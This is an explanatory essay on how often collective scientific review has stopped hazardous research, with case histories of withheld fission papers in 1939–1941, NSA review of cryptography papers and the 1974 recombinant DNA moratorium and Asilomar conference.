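# How often scientific review has stopped hazardous research

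## What it means for review to stop research

Hazardous research is scientific work that could seriously harm people outside the laboratory, either through an accident during the work or through later misuse of the results. Most of the known disputes over such research concern biology, where an experiment can produce a more dangerous virus. Physicists faced the problem with nuclear fission in 1939, and AI researchers have faced it more recently with the models they build. In each field, some scientists have asked others to wait, change their plans or leave a finding unpublished.

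In collective scientific review, people other than the authors judge a piece of research on grounds of hazard. They may be peers, a committee, a funder's panel or a journal's editors. A referee's rejection of a paper for weak statistics doesn't count, nor does a researcher's private decision to drop an idea. It is hard to count how often such review has stopped research, because there is no list of cases and people use "stopped" to mean several different things.

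### Accident and misuse

A hazard is anything that could do harm. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) distinguishes it from "risk", which also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For example, a freezer full of smallpox is always a hazard, but the risk depends a good deal on how well it is guarded.

Biologists distinguish the risk of accidents from the risk of deliberate misuse. Biosafety covers the containment and working practices that keep a pathogen from infecting a technician or escaping from the building. Biosecurity aims to keep material and knowledge from people who should not have them, and to prevent theft, diversion and deliberate release. The safeguards overlap only in part, since a sealed laboratory greatly reduces the risk of escape but does not prevent a stranger from misusing what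 is in the published paper.

Research is "dual use" when people do it for peaceful purposes but others could use the results to do harm. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) points out that this describes almost all of the life sciences. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel set up in 2005 to advise the US government, therefore supplied a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). It covers work that one could reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. The term is narrower mainly because it requires that the results could be misapplied directly.

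Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait, is a separate category, and much of it is uncontroversial. The dispute is over work that makes pathogens more dangerous. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF). The ban covers research that is intended to cause, causes or poses a substantial risk of causing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society.

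These definitions affect the refusal rate because they set the denominator. A committee that turns down the same three projects has refused 10% of its cases if it reviews only the 30 most worrying, but 1% if it reviews 300 that somebody might conceivably misuse.

### What can happen to the work

Review of a piece of research can have one of four outcomes. The work is *stopped* if its authors abandon it or someone with power over it refuses to let it proceed. It is *redirected* if its design or published content changes. Redaction, or publishing a finding without the details others would need to repeat it, counts as redirection. The work is *delayed* if it resumes after a wait, and *unaffected* if it carries on as before.

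The same decision can fit two of these labels. Suppose a funder refuses a grant and a laboratory in another country does the experiment two years later. The refusal stopped the project but only delayed the line of research, meaning the series of experiments that pursue one question or capability. Claims that review "works" or "never works" often fail to distinguish projects from lines of research, and the distinction matters most when the worry is that the knowledge will exist at all. The label also depends on when the case is assessed, because a delay looks the same as a stop until somebody resumes the work.

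It also matters who stopped the research. In a moratorium, researchers agree among themselves to suspend certain experiments for a time, as molecular biologists did with recombinant DNA in 1974. A moratorium can cross borders and include researchers with any source of funding, but it can't bind anyone who declines to join. A funding pause, such as the one the White House announced in October 2014 for certain gain-of-function studies, comes from a government and binds only those who take its money, whether or not they agree. Scientists may have asked for the pause or advised on its terms, and their advice may have been decisive. Even so, a funding pause is evidence of what scientists can achieve with a government's backing, and it should not be credited to self-restraint.

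### Where review can act

Review can stop research before an experiment begins, when a funder decides whether to pay for it, while it is running, or at publication. The U.S. government now provides for all four. A researcher who thinks a planned project may fall close to the banned category must first weigh its risks and benefits with a committee at their institution, called an institutional review entity. An independent panel then advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides. Once work has started, a researcher whose experiment may have entered that category must halt at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. At publication, stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review is only a suggestion, something editors "could consider". Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, so the arrangement has no track record yet.

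In 2004 a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink observed that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors have usually discussed the work with colleagues and presented preliminary results at meetings. The committee therefore wanted review to begin at the earliest stages of research. It also wanted a further check at publication, because publication still spreads a result more widely than anything else. The National Academies add that because careers depend on publishing, there is strong pressure against imposing restrictions at that stage. Review at publication also does almost nothing to reduce the risk of an accident, since the experiment is over and any resulting organism already exists.

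Early review has the opposite weakness, because reviewers have to judge results that nobody has seen, and some of the worrying ones will be surprises. Requiring researchers to stop mid-experiment when such a result appears is meant to address this, but it depends on them noticing and reporting the problem.

### Why nobody has a count

According to the National Academies, nobody collects figures across journals on how many papers editors reject or alter over dual-use concerns. The NSABB reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. Some observers took that small number to mean that there is little to worry about, and others that worrying research goes unnoticed. The available data were not enough to show which view was right.

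The second reading has some support. Many procedures rely on the lead scientist to flag a concern, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) cites many empirical studies in which few practitioners had the awareness this requires. Lead scientists also have a conflict of interest when their laboratory's income depends on the project whose hazards they are judging. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still warns that many researchers may not recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. The new American review panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should help, but the figures will cover only projects that federal agencies were considering funding.

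Work that people drop in private is harder still to find, because an idea abandoned after a conversation with a colleague leaves no paperwork. *The Chilling Effect* (2008) examined scientists whose research on sexual behaviour, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, had become politically controversial. Many of them censored themselves, in ways that ranged from small omissions to complete silence. They were responding to politics rather than hazard, so the study shows that researchers can privately withdraw from a subject, but it does not measure how many do so because they fear an accident or a weapon.

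In an earlier survey, the National Academies invited 10,000 American life scientists to say whether dual-use concerns had changed how they did their research. Only 1,570 (15.7%) completed it. Those who had thought about the subject were presumably more willing to answer, so the rate of such changes among respondents is probably higher than among everyone invited.

AI allows a direct comparison between public records and practitioners' reports. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI-related incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 85% of these the system was already in use, and ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems, nine of which ended before deployment, at stages such as problem formulation, data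 collection or model evaluation. Ethical concerns played a part in only 3 of 17 survey cases, which were the 12 abandoned systems and five that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not. The survey had only 28 usable respondents, but the direction of the bias is believable. Public records favour late and scandalous cases, so relying on them would give a wrong picture of both when and why organisations abandon systems.

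Even a well-documented refusal may not have prevented the work, because the researcher can seek other funding or move the work to another country. The U.S. government concedes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would take further legislation. Institutions that receive no federal funds are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Establishing that a line of research stopped therefore requires knowing what happened in laboratories the reviewers did not control.

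Some hazards turn out to be smaller than people feared. In 2013 researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, and withheld its genetic information because no antidote was known. Later work showed that existing antitoxins could block its toxin, according to the National Academies. The caution may have been sensible given the evidence at the time. But the number of halts can't be read as the number of disasters averted, because it includes cases like this one.

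### A board that refuses nothing

A university board might review 300 projects for hazard and refuse none. Critics could say that it approves projects without scrutinizing them, and the board could reply that its scientists do not propose dangerous projects.

If a university's review board has never refused a proposal, there are at least three possible explanations. The university's research may be harmless. Some of its scientists may have had hazardous ideas but never written them up because they knew the board would review them, in which case the board has been effective without refusing anyone. Or the board may have approved dangerous proposals.

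What the zero does provide is a limit on how often this board refuses projects of this sort. Let *p* be the chance that it refuses any given project, and treat the projects as independent draws. The chance of no refusals in *n* projects is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 projects the bound is 1%. A board with a long-run refusal rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of refusing none of 300 projects, and a board with a rate of 0.5% would have a 22% chance. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had begun to report complication rates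 of zero.

The bound applies to the refusal rate and doesn't by itself limit the share of submitted projects that are hazardous. The refusal rate is roughly that share multiplied by the fraction of hazardous projects that the board catches. If the board catches all of them, a refusal rate below 1% means that fewer than 1% of submissions are hazardous. If it catches one in ten, the same rate allows up to 10% to be hazardous, or 30 of the 300 projects. Neither calculation includes ideas that nobody submitted.

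Treating the projects as independent is also generous. Projects from one laboratory resemble each other, and a board that has approved the first will probably readily approve the next nine. If the 300 projects were 30 groups of ten, each approved or rejected as a whole, the board made only 30 independent decisions, and the bound rises to about 10%.

When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. A review board that has refused nothing could be tested in a similar way, by sending it some test proposals that outside experts consider hazardous or by having a second board judge the same files blind. Interviewing researchers about ideas they abandoned would help test the self-selection explanation. It would also help to know how many of the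 300 projects the board changed, since a board that refused none could still have had 60 experiments redesigned.

### Earlier catalogues of restraint

A few people have tried to list technologies that somebody could have pursued and did not. One such effort is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The project looks for situations in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. When the group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, was last revised in October 2023, it had three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also included a longer set of plausible cases that the group had not investigated, from airships to the genetic engineering of humans.

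Of the three, geoengineering comes closest to collective scientific review. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that climate scientists and activist groups effectively prevented research on deliberately cooling the planet. The taboo ended in 2006 after the editor of a major climate journal defied it, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. The taboo therefore only delayed work on paper, though opposition to outdoor experiments continued. In the vaccine case, ethics boards restrained the research, and AI Impacts says they were cautious because regulators suffer for approving something that goes badly but seldom for blocking something good. A committee judging its own colleagues' grants may well feel the opposite pressure, to approve them.

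AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. This method can show that restraint happens, but not how often. Because the search was for successes, it left out failed attempts, and three successes found this way are compatible with a success rate of 90% or of 1%. The group's own main doubt is whether anybody was strongly tempted, since it is unclear who could have captured the value at stake in these cases.

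Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, considered a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Governments made most of the decisions not to proceed, often because of cost, treaties or bureaucratic rivalry, and scientists reviewing each other's work played a small part. Maas thinks such surveys undercount abandoned technologies because they include only documented cases, and because later observers tend to assume that a technology that never appeared could not have worked.

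A case can also be wrongly counted as restraint when a technology declined for other reasons. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the limits of the batteries of the day are an obvious alternative explanation. If batteries were the cause, the case does not belong on a list of restraint. Maas has put his longlist at about 160 candidates, many of which still need much further investigation.

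## Withheld papers on nuclear fission and cryptography, 1939–1982

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two and release energy, a process called fission. If each split also released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would start a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had worried about such a reaction for years. In 1935 he had suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought the reaction he proposed wouldn't work, and they disliked the idea of secrecy.

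### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish on the subject if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the letter was more tentative. Szilard wrote that some restriction might be needed and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on one. Weeks passed without a cable. Meanwhile Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie that he too was working on fission, and did not mention secrecy. The French had good reason to expect Fermi to publish first if they waited. In mid-March *Nature* printed their finding that fission does release neutrons.

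Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. When the French note appeared, he concluded that no secret was left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determined whether a chain reaction was possible.

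At the end of March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

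The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's detection of neutrons. They had misunderstood the report, which concerned neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by return cable, but Joliot-Curie answered that he still wanted to publish.

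Since the correction changed nothing, the group's other reasons probably mattered more. Weart, drawing on the French scientists' recollections, reports several. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. The group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They wanted credit for their discoveries to help them raise money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had proposed without the support of any senior American. Even if every laboratory complied, they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

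This single group's refusal ended the agreement, because Columbia's physicists could no longer keep the work secret and would lose credit by staying silent. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom Fermi and Szilard had asked to decide, judged secrecy hopeless, and the *Physical Review* printed the papers. On 22 April *Nature* published a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

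### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Publication continued in the United States, where Szilard tried to stop papers one at a time. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper on nuclear reactor design. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay it.

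This method worked only if Szilard heard about a paper in time. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step towards plutonium but had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a more systematic procedure. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes how it worked. The National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee covering all fields of possible military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium under Breit. The scheme was voluntary. When journal editors doubted whether to publish a paper on fission, they sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman.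 Breit usually circulated it to the subcommittee's other five members and then told the editor whether to print it. He told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit, so that authors would still get credit for their work.

Editors and leading scientists agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's group controlled what American journals published on fission. It passed some papers as harmless and held others. There seems to be no published total of withheld papers. Weart names four, including Turner's, that their authors held back in early 1940, before the committee was operating. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, by Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946), announced plutonium. The *Physical Review* received the letter in January 1941 and printed it five years later, with a note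 that its authors had voluntarily withheld it. Breit's correspondence with Tate, which survives in the American Physical Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947*, might give a fuller count.

Even a full count of withheld papers would understate how much research went unpublished. The Smyth Report explains that most American physicists were soon doing war work, and that the committee came to receive almost no papers. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret.

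Withholding the papers delayed publication but did not slow the research, which accelerated. In February 1940 the army and navy transferred $6,000 for uranium work. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 projects, worth about $300,000, and the next month it decided to enlarge the programme. Five of the six members of Breit's subcommittee also sat on the government's Uranium Committee, which recommended what research to support, and Breit regularly consulted the sixth. The people withholding the papers were therefore helping to expand the research. They wanted to keep the results from Germany, not to prevent a bomb.

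### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

The best-known argument for withholding papers concerns graphite. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon, the element graphite is made of, absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the result secret, but did so at Pegram's request.

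German physicists measured carbon for themselves later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

His evidence for the error is good, because he cites the captured German report of January 1941. We can only guess what the Germans would have done with the correct figure. They might have rechecked their own measurement, perhaps looking for impurities, which can make graphite absorb more neutrons. They would then have needed to manufacture graphite pure enough for a reactor, build the reactor, and extract plutonium from it. Withholding the figure plausibly denied Germany a better route to a reactor, but it is much less certain that it prevented a German bomb. The credit for withholding it belongs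 to Szilard and Pegram rather than to Breit's committee, because Fermi had agreed to secrecy before the committee began its work.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the work in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In 1976 academic researchers proposed public-key cryptography, in which people publish the key for encrypting messages to them and keep the key for decrypting them private. Three computer scientists at MIT produced a workable version the following year. This was useful to banks and businesses, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break or learn about weaknesses in American codes.

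In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned the organisers of an engineering conference that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms export law. The NSA denied being behind the letter. The conference went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from the universities. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a more forceful intervention against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Davida had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the patent office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

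The NSA's director then asked for talks with academics and indicated that the agency might otherwise seek legal powers to review papers. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. In January 1981 it approved a two-year trial of voluntary review.

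Under this scheme, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers were free to ignore the outcome.

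Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge directly applicable to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, he also cited a Justice Department opinion that existing export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas. He advised the NSA to "stay ahead of others." An advisory panel to the National Science Foundation also criticized the scheme as unnecessary and likely to damage American research.

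### How many papers the NSA changed

Figures exist for both submissions and objections under the NSA scheme, unlike for Breit's committee. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987) counts about 200 papers by 1984, of which the agency challenged nine (4.5%). Authors modified six (3%) and withdrew three (1.5%), so the scheme stopped publication of those three, at least for a time. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman put the approval rate at about 93%.

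These rates cover only papers that authors chose to submit, and an author with a highly sensitive result might well have kept it from the agency. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. But participation seems to have been high at first. Wallerstein estimated that the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 200 submissions by 1984 would be more than half of its output, unless the field had grown quickly. Selective participation therefore probably does not fully explain the low rate of objections.

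The trial continued past its planned two years, but it relied on everyone who had a copy of a paper to cooperate. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported on a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox. The company said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, although the agency had no record of reviewing it. One of Merkle's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Gilmore could not be criminally charged, and Xerox decided not to sue.

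The ACM (1994), the main American computing society, found that review was continuing, that requests had been few and that some authors had agreed not to publish. It saw no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also described the arrangement as still in effect. By then the arrangement mattered little to the government's efforts to control cryptography. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), call the attempt to control research "a dramatic failure" and explain that officials turned instead to export controls on products. These controls had legal force and limited the use of strong encryption even inside the United States until the government largely dropped them in 2000.

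### Why the physicists withheld more

The size of the two communities does not explain the difference. Few laboratories could do the early fission experiments, and cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. Besides, Szilard's plan failed in 1939 because of one group of three people.

A shared enemy mattered more, though only once the danger felt immediate. The French feared Hitler in April 1939 and still published. By June 1940 German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. The cryptographers had no comparable emergency. Many of them also thought publication made the country safer, because businesses and private citizens needed good codes, and so disagreed with the NSA about which choice was dangerous.

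Authors also differed in where else they could publish. In 1939 the French could send their results to *Nature* regardless of what the *Physical Review* did. By 1940 the war had stopped publication on fission in Britain, France and Germany, and American editors were cooperating with Breit, so an author he turned down had almost nowhere else to publish. A cryptographer who disagreed with the NSA could still publish in the same journal. The scheme did not cover researchers abroad, and by 1989 anyone with a copy of a paper and a network connection could distribute it worldwide.

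## The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1971–1976

Szilard and the NSA tried to keep results out of print. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists went further and asked their colleagues not to do certain experiments at all. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They then put the joined DNA into a living cell, which copies it as the cell divides. The usual host was the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which is easy to grow in a laboratory but also lives in the human gut.

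### The experiment Berg put off

Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined Paul Berg's biochemistry laboratory at Stanford in December 1970. The laboratory was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz planned to copy SV40's genes in *E. coli* to investigate how they worked. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor there, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object.

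Pollack feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from the virus SV40 might spread those genes among people. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Nobody knew whether it caused cancer in humans, although early polio vaccines had accidentally exposed millions of people to it with no known ill effects.

Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz had not seriously considered the hazard before Pollack raised it, but she told Berg she would not go on with the project. She also had wider doubts about genetic engineering and thought that society, not scientists, should decide whether to pursue it. Berg consulted other scientists, and *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that some of them favoured waiting until more was known. By the end of 1971 Berg had postponed the experiment. Pollack's objection therefore counts as review by a peer, although Mertz's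 own moral doubts also contributed to the delay.

The laboratory still joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, but it gave up putting the product into living cells. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA, which could have made her the first person to clone a gene (copy it in a host cell). When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put her new molecules into *E. coli*, she answered that she had sterilised them instead because of the hazard.

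Recombinant DNA research continued after Mertz's project stopped. In early 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco, copied recombinant plasmids in *E. coli*. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry. The ones Cohen and Boyer used carried genes for antibiotic resistance rather than genes from a tumour virus.

John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy an animal gene. He had watched Mertz abandon her experiment, and he chose frog DNA partly because he expected it to cause less concern. The frog experiment had succeeded by October. Berg heard about it only afterwards and was upset because his group had lost the credit for cloning genes first. Yi thinks Berg's pause inadvertently gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. The pause in Berg's laboratory redirected the research towards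 different genes, and there is little sign that it slowed the field.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

Boyer described the plasmid work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a specialist meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. After about half an hour of discussion the next morning, the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, which *Science* printed in September, they asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem, but did not ask anybody to stop work.

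The Academy gave the job to Berg. He soon had another reason to worry because, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. In April 1974 Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

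In July they did so. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- Type 1 would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins where they did not already have it, or would combine resistance genes in ways unknown in nature.
- Type 2 would link DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

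For a third group of experiments, which put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, the letter advised only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. This substantial exemption covered Morrow's frog experiment and work on fruit-fly DNA by three of the letter's signers.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" conceded that concern about the research rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

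Eleven scientists signed, all based in the United States: Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Zinder. Only seven had attended the MIT meeting. By one account, which Fredrickson repeats, Cohen had asked to join the committee and Berg had turned him down. When Cohen then learned that the group had no plasmid expert, he worried that it would single out his field and threatened to write his own letter, so Berg invited him to sign. Boyer, Davis and Hogness followed. The late additions strengthened the appeal because Cohen and Boyer were leaders in the research it restricted.

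### Did everyone comply?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reaches the same conclusion. But the letter provided for no inspections, so "universally observed" can only mean that no breach came to light. Scientists had to publish to get credit, and publishing during the moratorium would have exposed a breach, but they could have done an experiment quietly and published after the moratorium ended.

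There is some direct evidence of compliance. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum in August 1974 and distributed hundreds of copies. He pledged to stop his ongoing Type 1 experiments and not to begin any of Type 2. In France, a government funding agency imposed similar limits when it reviewed grants that summer, so the limits were not simply voluntary for researchers who depended on its money. Nobody seems to have counted how many experiments the moratorium held up worldwide.

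Some molecular biologists may have broken the unwritten agreement about plasmids, as some reportedly broke an earlier written agreement about virus samples. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, worked with hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. In 1971 Watson, then director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to share them. Lewis supplied samples, and he persuaded NIH to require other laboratories to sign a memorandum accepting precautions before they received such viruses. Fredrickson reports that a number of the researchers who signed the memorandum did not keep to it.

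The moratorium was easier to keep than Szilard's pact. It lasted only seven months, and a meeting to reconsider it was already planned. Its signatories included the most prominent people in the field, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of an enzyme that others needed. Researchers could also continue experiments outside the two deferred types. The organisers of the 1975 meeting later wrote of the "more limited conduct of research" during the pause, which implies that much work continued.

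Commercial plans also continued during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. This did not go against the letter, which had asked only for certain experiments to stop. But some Stanford scientists objected, and a university official acknowledged that it was awkward to file for a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety.

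### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen the invitees, about 90 from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries. Most were molecular biologists, and a few were lawyers. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

Baltimore told the opening session that the agenda excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the techniques. He thought the ethical and political questions could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. One working group nevertheless warned about military uses in its report and recommended a treaty to ban them. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. Science for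 the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and asked them to extend the moratorium until the public had more say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

Expertise in infectious disease was also limited. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. The members admitted they had too little experience.

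Participants disagreed sharply during the first two days. A panel on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, worried that they would become law. Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped start, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. A panel on animal viruses thought most work could go ahead under existing safety rules for tumour viruses, but Lewis, the only dissenter, wanted researchers to wait for safer bacteria and viruses to carry the new DNA. A day later the panel unanimously endorsed such carriers, so Lewis seems to have moved it some way towards his position.

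On the third evening, a group of lawyers explained that after an accident a technician might sue the head of a laboratory, and injured members of the public might sue as well. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson, who worked from tape recordings and interviews, writes that the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. The conference also had to end at noon the next day, which probably helped.

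The organising committee spent the night drafting a statement. In the morning an overwhelming majority agreed that the pause was over and that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. The vote on the whole statement was hurried, and Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg. Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

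### Matching containment to risk

The conference replaced most of the moratorium with graded precautions. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues divided experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and recommended stronger containment at each level. Because nobody could yet measure the risks, they wanted the precautions to start strict and be relaxed as evidence accumulated.

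Containment took two forms. Physical containment used equipment and working practices, from laboratory coats at the lowest level to airlocks and compulsory showers at the highest. Biological containment used bacteria, plasmids and viruses that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory if physical containment failed. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, championed biological containment at the meeting.

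The statement asked researchers to defer a few experiments that still seemed too dangerous: those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those using toxin genes, and those using more than ten litres of any recombinant culture that could make harmful products.

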